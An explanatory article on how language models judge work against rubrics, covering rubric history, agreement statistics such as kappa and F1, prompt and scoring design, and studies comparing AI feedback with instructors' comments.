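# Rubric-Constrained Evaluation by Language Models

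## What is a rubric, and what is it supposed to do for an AI judge?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging work, often with a description of what the work looks like at each level of quality. Teachers have marked essays with rubrics for decades. Since about 2023, AI developers and researchers have also asked large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to mark work with rubrics. An LLM that marks work is called an LLM judge. It may score a student's essay, a summary, a research report or, very often, the output of another model. Its users usually want a score and a critique that explains the score and helps someone improve the work.

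The simplest way to have a model judge a piece of work is to paste it in and ask for the model's opinion. This produces a free-form judgement, which is a score or critique made without a rubric. In *iRULER*, a paper about a writing tool of that name, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that many people find AI feedback more detailed and easier to understand than an instructor's comments. But they object that it tends to be generic, doesn't let anyone see why the work got its score, and arrives as a stream of text with no clear next step. One participant in their research, working with free-form comments, wished the tool would "target the specific sentence that we think can be improved". Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem for AI developers in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for LLMs. They object that an overall verdict combines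 many qualities into one coarse signal. A developer who sees 6 out of 10 cannot tell whether the facts or the tone lowered the score.

### From the classroom to the prompt

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red. In the fifteenth century a rubric was a section heading in a book, and monks who copied sacred texts began each major section with a large red letter. This history comes from the education researcher James Popham's article for teachers, ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997). Popham jokes that specialists in educational measurement borrowed the word for their scoring rules because "scoring guide" was too easy to understand. He says a rubric has three parts: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for scoring.

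A criterion is one quality that the rubric covers, such as organisation or factual accuracy. A level description sets out what work at a given score on that criterion looks like. The scoring strategy can be holistic or analytic. With a holistic rubric, the marker weighs all the criteria together and gives one overall score. With an analytic rubric, the marker scores each criterion separately, and an aggregation rule, such as a weighted average, may then combine the scores. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), drawing on a 2007 research review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby, advises that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for identifying one student's strengths and needs, while holistic rubrics are easier and cheaper for assessing whole populations.

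A criterion can also be a yes/no question, such as "Does the summary give the date of the ruling?" Such a question is called a check, and a rubric made of checks is a checklist. Many educators would not call a checklist a rubric, because it has no level descriptions. AI researchers are less strict. Chen and colleagues count checklists as "atomic" rubrics, the finest-grained kind, and regard holistic rubrics as only a precursor to true rubrics.

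### A constructed example

The following paragraph, both critiques of it and the rubric are inventions for illustration. The paragraph is weak on purpose.

> The town library should open on Sundays. Many people work all week. The library also has a good collection of old maps. Other towns did this and it was a success. Opening longer would cost money, but it is worth it because libraries are important.

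A free-form critique might run like this:

> This is a thoughtful paragraph on an issue that matters to the community, and the writer's enthusiasm comes through. The argument could go deeper, and the ideas could flow more smoothly in places. More detail and more varied sentences would keep the reader engaged. It may also help to consider the audience and possible objections. Overall, this is a solid effort with potential, and I give it 7/10.

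Now suppose that the judge has an analytic rubric with two criteria:

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No claim has any support | Some claims have support, but a reader could not check it | Every main claim has support that a reader could check |
| Organisation | The sentences could stand in any order | Most sentences serve the main claim, but at least one does not | Every sentence serves the main claim and follows from the one before |

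A critique tied to it might be:

> Evidence is at level 2. "Other towns did this and it was a success" offers some support, but it doesn't name a town or say how success was measured. To reach level 3, the argument would need to include a named town, its Sunday visitor numbers, and the cost. Organisation is also at level 2. The sentence about old maps has nothing to do with Sundays and should be cut, and the point about people who work all week should be connected to the day they are free.

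Almost every sentence of the free-form critique would apply equally well to a paragraph about school lunches. The rubric-based critique applies only to this paragraph, and the writer can dispute its judgment about whether the maps sentence serves the main claim. But it misses that the paragraph's last sentence is close to circular (the library deserves money because libraries are important), since neither criterion covers reasoning. A good critic with no rubric might well have caught this.

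### The rubric as a constraint

A request such as "give feedback on this paragraph" leaves a language model with an enormous number of plausible answers. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model without constraints may favour what is statistically probable over what is useful, and polite, all-purpose remarks are probable almost anywhere. They describe the rubric, a small table of criteria and levels, as a structured constraint on the model's "vast output space". The instructions require the model to attach every comment to a criterion and a level, which rules out remarks that belong to no criterion.

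A rubric most visibly limits the scores a judge can return. With two criteria and three levels each, as in the library example, there are only nine possible combinations. With four criteria and five levels each, a set-up that Bai and colleagues use to illustrate their tool, there are 625. The rationale, the text in which a judge explains its score, remains open-ended, but the judge must now use it to argue for one level over the neighbouring ones.

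A rubric in a prompt is a soft constraint, though, because it is an instruction that a model can follow loosely. One iRULER user noticed that suggestions under "Organisation" also changed the grammar, and wanted to reword the criterion so that it covered only structure. iRULER's structure also didn't keep its suggested revisions short, and a user complained that the texts grew longer and longer with no added content. Vague level descriptions weaken the constraint further. Popham had already mocked rubrics whose top level amounted to "a superior response", since a teacher could learn from them only that really good answers are really good. An LLM judge given such a rubric is nearly as unconstrained as one given none.

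Bai and colleagues offer the argument in their discussion, as part of their explanation of why their tool helped people revise essays. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by counting stray remarks in critiques written with and without a rubric.

The same paper sets out six guidelines for feedback from an AI system. Feedback should be:

- specific: it refers to explicit criteria that writers can judge for themselves;
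- scaffolded: it follows a template with levels and weights, so that users need not invent a standard from nothing;
- justified: it gives reasons why the work earned this level and not another;
- actionable: it shows what change would bring the work to a higher level;
- qualified: it rests on criteria that have themselves passed a review, for which Bai and colleagues use a "rubric-of-rubrics";
- refinable: it lets users change the criteria when their idea of good work changes.

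"Accurate" is not on the list. A critique could satisfy all six guidelines and still give an essay the wrong mark.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who recommend rubrics for LLM judges tend to conflate the claims that rubrics make judgements more focused, better justified, more actionable and more accurate. A rubric can improve judgements in one of these ways without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

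To show that rubrics improve focus, a researcher has to compare critiques of the same work, with and without a rubric, and find less filler and more comment on the qualities that matter. Justification is harder to establish because the evidence has to connect the stated reason to the score, and a model can write a convincing rationale that has little to do with what produced the score. Bai and colleagues raise this problem about explanations in general. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a paper on open-source software for rubric-based judging, warn that even the explanations their own system requires for each criterion are after-the-fact rationalisations. Whether feedback is actionable depends on what people do with it, so writers calling it helpful doesn't show that their next draft is better. Accuracy has to be measured against a standard outside the judge, usually the scores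 of human experts.

Research on human markers gives a good reason to consider accuracy separately from a rubric's other aims. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) asked more than 300 university students, many of them working teachers, to mark an essay on globalisation out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Some marked an eloquent essay that did not answer the question, and others marked one that answered it fully but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Only 10 points on the rubric were for mechanics like these. Even so, education students who used it gave the eloquent essay an average of 68 and the correct one 58.5. Markers also gave the eloquent essay an average of 8.6 of the 15 points for citation, although it cited no sources.

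The rubric did not make the markers agree more either. In all four groups, scores for the same essay varied more with the rubric than without it. Among the education students who marked the eloquent essay, the standard deviation rose from 10.5 to about 15. Rezaei and Lovorn had expected the opposite, and they acknowledge earlier studies, including Jonsson and Svingby's review, that found teachers more reliable with a rubric. Their own markers had almost no training with this rubric, and they all marked without it first, so the experiment does not show that rubrics fail in general. It does show that a first impression can decide all five of a marker's scores, even when each has its own criterion, and that the sub-scores can then seem to justify a wrong mark.

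### How to read agreement figures

Researchers mostly test accuracy by measuring human agreement, which is how closely a judge's scores match those of human raters. They also report inter-judge agreement, which is how closely the scores of several LLM judges match one another. High inter-judge agreement does not guarantee high human agreement, because models can make the same mistake.

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same score. It can be very misleading when one score is much more common than the other. Suppose human experts apply a single check to 100 answers, passing 90 and failing 10. Judge A passes all 100. Judge B distinguishes good answers from bad ones but wrongly passes some and wrongly fails others.

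| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, of the 90 that the experts passed | 90 | 83 |
| Fails, of the 10 that the experts failed | 0 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 for failing answers | 0 | 0.58 |
| F1 for passing answers | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both judges agree with the experts 90 percent of the time, even though Judge A is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected if both raters passed and failed at random at their actual rates, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For Judge A, *c* is 0.9, so kappa is zero. For Judge B, *c* is 0.788 and kappa is about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. By a common convention, which Bai and colleagues follow, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate,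 values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and values above 0.80 are almost perfect.

F1 measures how well a judge finds one kind of case, such as failing answers. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answers the judge failed that the experts also failed) and recall (the share of the answers the experts failed that the judge also failed), so it is low if either is low. Judge B failed 14 answers, including 7 of the 10 that the experts failed, so its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.7 and its F1 0.58. The score depends heavily on which kind of case the researcher counts. When F1 is calculated for passing answers instead, the useless judge scores slightly higher, as the last row of the table shows.

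When a judge scores on a scale, the size of its errors also matters. When Rao and Callison-Burch had a Gemini model rate chatbot conversations on four criteria with ordered levels, it matched the reference level exactly in only 38 to 58 percent of cases, but it was within one level in 85 to 93 percent. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one.

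Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle more than two raters, missing scores and different kinds of scale. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions. The meaning of a high alpha depends heavily on who the raters are. Bai and colleagues ran the same model five times over 640 student essays and got an alpha of 0.95 for the total score, so the model was very consistent with itself. Its quadratic weighted kappa against the human experts was 0.68.

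Rank correlation, usually Spearman's coefficient, compares only the order in which two raters place the work. Ohio State University's *Rubric Reliability*, a guide for teachers, distinguishes consensus, where raters give the same score, from consistency, where their scores rise and fall together. A judge that marks every essay ten points below the experts has a perfect rank correlation with them and a percent agreement of zero. The difference between the two results comes from strictness, which is how readily a judge and rubric together fail work, including correct work.

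Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply the same checklists to reports from three AI research systems. The two judges agreed on 78.5 percent of individual checks, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. They ranked the three systems in the same order. But Claude's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.69, 0.62 and 0.58, while Gemini's were 0.81, 0.77 and 0.62. With a pass mark of 0.7, all three systems would fail under Claude and two would pass under Gemini.

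## How does a model turn a rubric into a score and a critique?

In rubric-based judging, a language model and ordinary software split the task. The software builds a prompt from the rubric and the work being judged, sends it to the model, reads the answer and does most of the arithmetic. The model picks a level for each criterion and writes the reasons. Whoever sets up the judge has to make a choice at almost every step, so two judges with the same rubric can return different scores.

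### What goes into the prompt

The model needs at least the work, the task the work was meant to fulfil, and the rubric. iRULER, software by Bai and colleagues, sends the model the writing task, the user's draft, and one criterion with all its level descriptions. The model compares the draft with each description and selects the level that fits best.

Designers also give the model general instructions about how to judge. These can change how strict it is even when the rubric stays the same, and a user who reads only the rubric won't see them. Bai and colleagues tell the model to take a "moderate evaluation approach" and to avoid harsh penalties for minor errors. In Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch tell the model to be strict about facts but flexible about wording, and to accept a point that the work only implies.

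Some prompts include a reference answer or a few pieces of work that people have already marked. Rao and Callison-Burch tested marked examples on students' chemistry answers, using Gemini 3 Flash to decide whether each answer met each criterion. The model matched the human graders in 78.0 percent of 819 decisions without examples and in 80.7 percent with five. Adding the examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 others wrong. Autorubric balances passes and failures among the examples, because a model shown mostly passes may be biased toward passing work.

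### One call or several

The software can ask the model about the whole rubric in one request or make a separate request for each criterion. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) describes a software library for checklists that supports both methods. iRULER and Autorubric make separate requests.

A judgement on one criterion can influence the next, as seems to have happened when human markers gave an eloquent essay credit for sources it didn't cite. A model that scores each criterion in a separate call can't see the scores it gave on the others, but it still reads the whole essay each time, so eloquence can influence every call. This method also takes many calls. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of Claude and Gemini on research reports had 931 checks and took 5,586 judgements. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and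 colleagues, 2026), separate calls improved accuracy on some criteria and reduced it on others.

### The form of the answer

Software can't easily calculate with a paragraph of prose, so designers make the model answer in a fixed format, usually JSON, which is plain text with labelled fields. For a check, Autorubric requires a verdict of "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", followed by a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites the work. For a criterion with levels, the model returns the number of the option it chooses. Models tend to favour options in certain positions on a list, so the software shuffles the options and attaches a fixed value to each one.

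A "cannot assess" verdict needs its own scoring rule. Suppose a report meets seven of ten equally weighted checks and fails two, and the model can't assess the last because an attachment is missing. If the software skips that check, which is Autorubric's default, the report scores 7/9, or 0.78. The report scores 0.70 if the software counts the check as a failure, and 0.75 if it gives half credit.

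The format also determines whether the rationale comes before or after the score. A language model generates text in order, so the rationale can influence the score only if it comes first. Autorubric puts the verdict first. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained a judge to write its feedback before the score. The order matters less for current models that reason at length before they answer, since they may reach a verdict before filling in any field.

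### Scores between the levels

A model produces text in small units called tokens. Before it writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Normally the software keeps only the score that the model writes. With probability weighting, it takes an average of all the possible scores:

*r* = Σ(*p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ) / Σ*p*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is a possible score, *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for it, and *r* is the result. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. Its most likely answer is 3, but the weighted score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities changes nothing here because they add up to 1, but it matters when the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't valid scores. For a check, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so the weighted score is the probability of "yes".

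*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used this weighting to solve two problems. On a scale of 1 to 5, models often gave nearly everything the same score, such as 3. They also returned whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, and the many ties hid small differences in quality. Weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers sampled its answer 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. On another rank measure, Kendall's tau, GPT-4 did better without weighting, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how ties affect that measure.

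Weighting doesn't help enough when a model is poor at predicting what people value. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to predict how satisfied people were, from 1 to 4, with their conversations with an IT-help chatbot. The model's most likely answer had a root-mean-square error of 1.19 points, and the weighted average reduced this to 0.90. Predicting the average rating for every conversation would have produced an error of only 0.82.

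The method is still used, sometimes on much finer scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scores other models' answers from 0 to 100 for adherence to human values. If GPT-4o gives a 60 percent probability to a score of 30 and a 40 percent probability to a score of 40, the answer gets the weighted average, 34.

The weighted average can mislead, though, because a model that splits its probability evenly between levels 2 and 4 gets a score of 3, a level to which it gave no probability. The formula also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though few rubric writers try to make them equal. And no level description corresponds to a score of 3.6, so the model has to write a critique that justifies a whole-number level instead of the reported score.

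### Why, Why Not and How To

In most systems, the model justifies only the level it chose. iRULER also has the model explain why it rejected the others. In one call per criterion, the model selects one level and explains its decision on every level. The explanation for the selected level is the "Why", and each of the others is a "Why Not". Each explanation must start with a short overall assessment, followed by concrete examples from the draft. The user sees a table with the chosen levels marked and can click a cell to read its explanation.

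The model generates a "How To" in another call, which the software makes only when the user picks a target level and asks for a revision. The prompt contains the draft, the criterion, the current and target levels, and the Why Not that the model has already written for the target. Bai and colleagues instruct the model to make the fewest changes that would reach the target and to justify each one in the language of the rubric. The software displays the changes as coloured edits in the draft, which the user can accept or reject one by one. The user can also pick a lower target level to see what weaker work would look like.

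In the library example, the paragraph needed a named town and its visitor numbers to reach level 3 for evidence. A How To call could produce a sentence with both, but the model has no such numbers, so it would have to make them up or leave a gap for the writer to fill.

Mistakes also carry over from one call to the next. If the Why Not is based on a misreading of the draft, the How To will repair a fault that isn't there. The published prompt doesn't tell the model to score its own revision, so users have to request a new assessment to find out whether the text has reached the target. The instruction to change as little as possible doesn't always work either, since one iRULER user complained that the texts kept growing.

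### From several results to one score

Once the software has a result for every criterion, it applies the aggregation rule. The simplest rule for a checklist is the pass rate, which is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of checks. If some checks matter more, the software adds up the weights of the checks that passed and divides by the total weight.

iRULER uses a weighted sum for criteria with levels. The weights add up to 100, and the software multiplies each weight by the chosen level, adds the results and divides by the number of levels. In the example that Bai and colleagues give, the weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a draft reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5:

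(25 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 3) / 5 = 280 / 5 = 56

The draft gets 56 out of 100. A draft at the lowest level on every criterion would still get 20, because that level counts as 1. A weighted sum also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A draft with levels of 5, 2, 3 and 1 would also get 56, although it is excellent on one criterion and as bad as possible on another.

Autorubric adds penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. Suppose an answer can earn 10, 6 and 4 points on three checks and lose 5 for an invented source. If it passes only the first two checks and invents a source, its score is (10 + 6 − 5) / 20 = 0.55. The software raises any negative total to zero.

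Where one serious fault should sink the work, a designer may require every check to pass. This rule is much stricter than it looks. Suppose that each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 percent of good work and that their errors are independent. The chance that a good piece of work passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the rule allows at most one failure, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 91 percent. Longer checklists make both rules stricter:

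| Number of checks | Good work that passes if every check must pass | Good work that passes if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |

Errors on different checks are rarely independent, since a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several related checks wrong. If all ten checks were wrong on exactly the same pieces of work, 95 percent of good work would pass under either rule. Most checklists probably fall between independent errors and this complete overlap.

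Allowing one failure also lets through work with a real fault. Suppose an otherwise good report contains an invented source, and the check for invented sources always catches it. The report never passes if every check must pass, but if one failure is allowed, it passes whenever the other nine checks do, which happens 63 percent of the time. A designer could instead fail any report with an invented source and allow one failure among the remaining checks.

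A judge may not need a total score to compare two pieces of work. Huynh and colleagues use Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An essay with levels 4, 3 and 3 beats one with 3, 3 and 3. Neither 4, 2, 3 nor 3, 3, 3 beats the other, because the rule doesn't let a higher level on one criterion make up for a lower level on another. They chose this rule because they didn't know how the human raters had weighed the criteria in their overall scores.

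A model can also combine its ratings into a score itself. In a system that Bai and colleagues built for comparison with iRULER, the model rates four qualities "mentally" and then gives a single score out of 100. Nobody can recompute that score because the model doesn't report the four ratings or their weights.

When several models judge the same work, the software has to combine their verdicts too. Autorubric can take a majority vote on each criterion, require all judges to agree, or accept a pass from any one of them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on chatbot conversations, repeated votes by the same model raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points.

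### How the method developed

The systems from 2023 and 2024 ran on models far weaker than today's, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how accurate current judges are. But later systems have kept much of the earlier designs.

Besides probability weighting, G-Eval introduced judging steps that the model wrote itself. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of one quality, such as coherence, and a scale of 1 to 5 with no description of the levels in between. The model used these to write a short procedure, for example to identify the article's main points and check whether the summary covered them. The researchers then included the procedure in the prompt for every summary. Without these steps, the average correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.514 to 0.500. G-Eval's answer form had space only for a score, so it produced no critique.

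Prometheus added full level descriptions and written feedback. Kim and colleagues wanted a judge that researchers could run themselves, since GPT-4 was expensive and its owner could change it without notice. They wrote 50 rubrics, each with one criterion and a description of all five levels, and had GPT-4 expand the set to 1,000. GPT-4 also wrote 100,000 sample responses with feedback and scores, which the team used to train Prometheus, an open model with 13 billion parameters. On 45 rubrics, its scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. Prometheus needed a reference answer that deserved full marks, which many users don't have. Prometheus 2 followed in 2024.

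LLM-Rubric (2024) accounts for disagreement among human raters. Hashemi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 nine separate questions about each IT-help conversation, on topics such as conciseness and citation quality. They fed the probabilities of all its answers into a small neural network, which learned to predict the score a particular person would give. The network had one set of parameters shared by all raters and another for each individual. The method cut the error on overall satisfaction from 0.90 to 0.42 points. Without the individual parameters the error was 0.60, so much of the gain came from learning people's habits. Even the full system had a correlation of only 0.35 with the human ratings, and it needed hundreds of human scores for training. RULERS (2026) also fits its scores to human ones.

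Other researchers used yes/no questions instead of levels. TICK (2024) has a model write a list of these questions for each instruction and uses the pass rate as the score. Zhou and Tan rebuilt it with GPT-5 models and tried it on 100 pairs of responses. The response that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. Ties are common when a score can take only a few values.

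CheckEval, by contrast, uses one checklist for a whole set of texts. People first define broad criteria, and the system then "decomposes, diversifies, and filters them", in the words of *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). CheckEval's developers were mainly worried that different models gave the same text different scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *CheckEval* that average agreement among 12 judge models rose by 0.45 with checklists. The scores also correlated strongly with human judgements.

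By 2026, researchers had many techniques but no common way to combine them. Autorubric implements many of them in one piece of software, where a single rubric can mix yes/no checks, ordered levels and unordered categories.

*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) adapts a language model to convert the work and each level description into vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of generating text. The software measures how closely the direction of the work's vector matches that of each level's vector, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It then multiplies these similarities by 100 and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The multiplication amplifies small differences, so a level whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's comes out about 2.7 times as likely.

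The software can store a rubric's vectors and reuse them for every new piece of work. A judgement then takes about 28 milliseconds, whether each level description has 10 tokens or 3,000. An ordinary judge built on the same base model slowed from 32 to 516 milliseconds as the descriptions got longer, because it had to process the rubric again every time.

RubriX chose the exact level in 75.4 percent of cases on new rubrics of the kind it was trained on, compared with 57.1 percent for Jev, a commercial judge that also works without generating text. But Jev was the most accurate on six of eight sets of human-labelled work, and it led RubriX by 14 percentage points on checks of legal answers. RubriX doesn't write a rationale, so anyone who wants a critique still needs a model that generates text.

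## Does a rubric make critiques shorter and better focused?

People who call an AI critique verbose may mean that its comments are too long, that there are too many of them, or that they are about the wrong things. A critique can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it might make ten comments of six words each, or only one short comment about commas when the writer's argument is circular.

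A rubric should discourage comments that belong to no criterion, as Bai and colleagues argue when they describe it as a constraint on output. But it could also make critiques longer, because a judge with an analytic rubric has to comment on every criterion, even where the work has no interesting problem. With ten criteria, the judge may make ten comments on a paragraph where a teacher with two things to say would make only two. A list of criteria also doesn't limit the length of each comment.

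### Matching a model's comments to a teacher's

The most detailed evidence comes from a comparison with real teachers' comments. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) collected 564 drafts by 155 university students, along with the assignments, rubrics and 8,240 instructor annotations. Most of the written comments invited students to think further about things like voice or the development of an idea, and few prescribed a correction. The instructors left more than half of the 8,186 paragraphs without any comment in the text.

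The researchers had five models comment on the 3,499 paragraphs that did have one. The models were GPT-5.1, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They varied the prompts to produce 74 configurations and scored each with UniMatch, which measures how closely a model's comments resemble the instructor's.

UniMatch first splits all feedback into feedback units, which are self-contained comments on one aspect of the work. "This paragraph is well-written, but try to make it more concise" contains two. A language model then rates the similarity of every model unit to every instructor unit, from 0 for unrelated or contradictory comments to 4 for nearly equivalent ones. Two comments on the same aspect that make different points about it would get about 2. Finally, an algorithm pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high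 as possible. If *S* is that total, *m* the number of model units and *t* the number of instructor units, then:

precision = *S* / 4*m*

recall = *S* / 4*t*

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an instructor made two comments on a paragraph and a model made five. In the best pairing, one of the model's comments matches an instructor's comment perfectly (4 points) and another matches partly (2 points). Precision is then 0.30 (6/20), recall is 0.75 (6/8) and F1 is 0.43. If the model had made only the perfectly matched comment, precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 0.67. The shorter critique scores higher on F1 even though it misses one of the instructor's points completely.

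The automatic steps seem reliable. On 120 pairs of comments, the model's similarity ratings correlated at 0.81 with the average of two human annotators' ratings. A writing expert also ranked 60 pieces of feedback, three for each of 20 paragraphs, and the ranking correlated at 0.84 with F1. But the expert ranked them against the instructor's comments, so this test shows that UniMatch measures resemblance to the instructor, which may differ from usefulness to the student. UniMatch also counts comments and ignores their length, so it penalizes a 100-word comment no more than a ten-word one.

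### The effect of allowing only one comment

One version of the prompt asked for concise feedback of "a few sentences" but set no limit on the number of comments. The other told the model to find the most important point in the paragraph and make one comment in a fixed format. The table shows F1 for both versions, with and without the rubric. All these prompts also listed six kinds of feedback, such as praise, clarification and mistakes.

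| Model | One comment, no rubric | One comment, rubric | No limit, no rubric | No limit, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.268 | 0.254 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.278 | 0.277 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.285 | 0.312 | not tested | 0.179 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.288 | 0.316 | not tested | 0.136 |

The limit made far more difference than the rubric. It raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.136 to 0.316, while adding the rubric to the limited prompt raised the score only from 0.288 to 0.316. Llama did slightly worse with the rubric. None of the 74 configurations reached an F1 of 0.4, so even the best critiques had little in common with the instructors'.

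With no limit, GPT-5.1 made 17,739 comments, or about five per paragraph, although the prompt had asked it to be concise. With the limit, it made 3,892. The 13,847 extra comments raised recall only from 0.273 to 0.294. Most of the points the instructors cared about were still missing, so the low recall came more from the model's choice of what to comment on than from the limit.

Across all the configurations, the number of comments correlated with F1 at −0.84. This is partly arithmetic. The published precision and recall imply that the instructors made about 5,360 comments. Even if 17,739 model comments had included a perfect match for every one of them, F1 would have been only 0.46, whereas with 3,892 comments it could have reached 0.84. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues defend penalizing extra comments, arguing that too much feedback overwhelms students. That is reasonable for a student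 facing a page of notes, but excess feedback matters less to a writer who can skim, and F1 penalizes it equally in both cases.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the list of feedback types. Without the list, GPT-5.1 made only 6,764 comments when it had no limit, and limiting it to one comment per paragraph raised its F1 from 0.253 to 0.296, a much smaller gain than with the list. Apparently the model tried to comment on every type in the list. It could easily do the same with a rubric's criteria.

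The only evidence comes from the three small models. In six comparisons without a limit or examples, adding the rubric increased the number of comments five times, by 2 to 11 percent, and reduced it once, by 11 percent. The researchers didn't run GPT-5.1 or Qwen without a limit or a rubric, so the results don't show whether a rubric alone makes a stronger model more selective.

Examples worked much better. When the unlimited prompt with the rubric and the list also included five instructor comments, GPT-5.1 made 4,371 comments instead of 17,739, and its F1 rose from 0.136 to 0.285. Adding these examples had most of the effect of the explicit limit.

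### What the rubric added

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues call the rubric's effect "essentially neutral" and offer two reasons. The first is that a well-written prompt already supplies most of the structure that a rubric would. The second is that the course rubrics mainly describe whether a draft does what the assignment requires, which most drafts do. The instructors instead commented on how well students had carried out their ideas.

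The rubric's effect was neutral on average, but it varied by model and prompt. When the prompt included the limit and the list of feedback types, adding the rubric didn't change the small models' scores but raised both larger models' scores by about 10%. The gains were bigger on paragraphs where the instructor had made exactly one comment. F1 on those paragraphs rose from 0.334 to 0.387 for Qwen and from 0.336 to 0.371 for GPT-5.1. The rubric also helped the small models when the prompt had no list of feedback types, raising Llama's score on all paragraphs from 0.183 to 0.203 and Mistral's from 0.235 to 0.251. This is consistent with the idea that a rubric helps most when nothing else in the prompt serves the same purpose. Capable models also seem able to use a rubric to choose somewhat better what to comment on.

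However, the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. Whenever the researchers added it, they also added the assignment instructions, which might help a model choose better comments even without a rubric.

Instructors' comments are also only one standard of good feedback. Two good teachers might pick different faults in the same paragraph, and the paper doesn't report how well one teacher's comments would match another's, so we can't tell how far an F1 of 0.32 is from human performance. A comment that the instructor didn't make can still be right. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on students' project proposals. A human assessor approved 90 percent of its comments on aspects that the instructor hadn't mentioned. Low precision in SEFORA may therefore mean that a model makes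 many sound but secondary points, which is still poor focus for a student with an hour to revise.

### Specific comments on the wrong level

A comment can be closely tied to a text and still misjudge its quality. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) tested this with school essays that people had already scored on traits such as content and word choice. They gave GPT-5.1 one of three prompts: the human scores with the rubric's descriptions of those levels, the scores alone, or the full rubric without the scores.

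Three small language models, each trained to assess one quality, then rated the feedback. Specificity combined the share of feedback sentences that referred to the essay with the share of the essay the feedback covered. Helpful feedback gave advice the student could act on. Valid feedback fitted the rubric's description of the level the human scorer had chosen. The table shows how often each prompt produced the highest-rated feedback for an essay.

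| Information in the prompt | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and rubric | 56.7% | 40.7% | 63.7% |
| Scores only | 2.2% | 9.5% | 27.3% |
| Rubric only | 41.1% | 49.8% | 9.0% |

One of the two prompts with a rubric gave the most specific feedback for nearly every essay. This is the best evidence that criteria tie comments to the text. But the specificity measure gives higher scores to feedback that covers more of the essay, which isn't the same as focus. A critique that identified only the one fault that mattered could score lower than one that commented on every paragraph.

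The rubric-only prompt came first of the three for validity only 9 percent of the time, which doesn't mean that the other 91 percent of its feedback was wrong. It was at a disadvantage because the other two prompts revealed the human score, and one of them included the description used in the validity test. Still, most LLM judges work with a rubric and no human score, because they are used to produce the score. If such a judge rates an essay at level 4 when an expert would rate it at level 2, its comments can be specific and practical but suited to a much better essay.

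The rubric-only prompt did best on helpfulness. One possible reason is that all three prompts called for only positive feedback when the writing was strong, and a model that wasn't given an essay's high score may have found more to fix.

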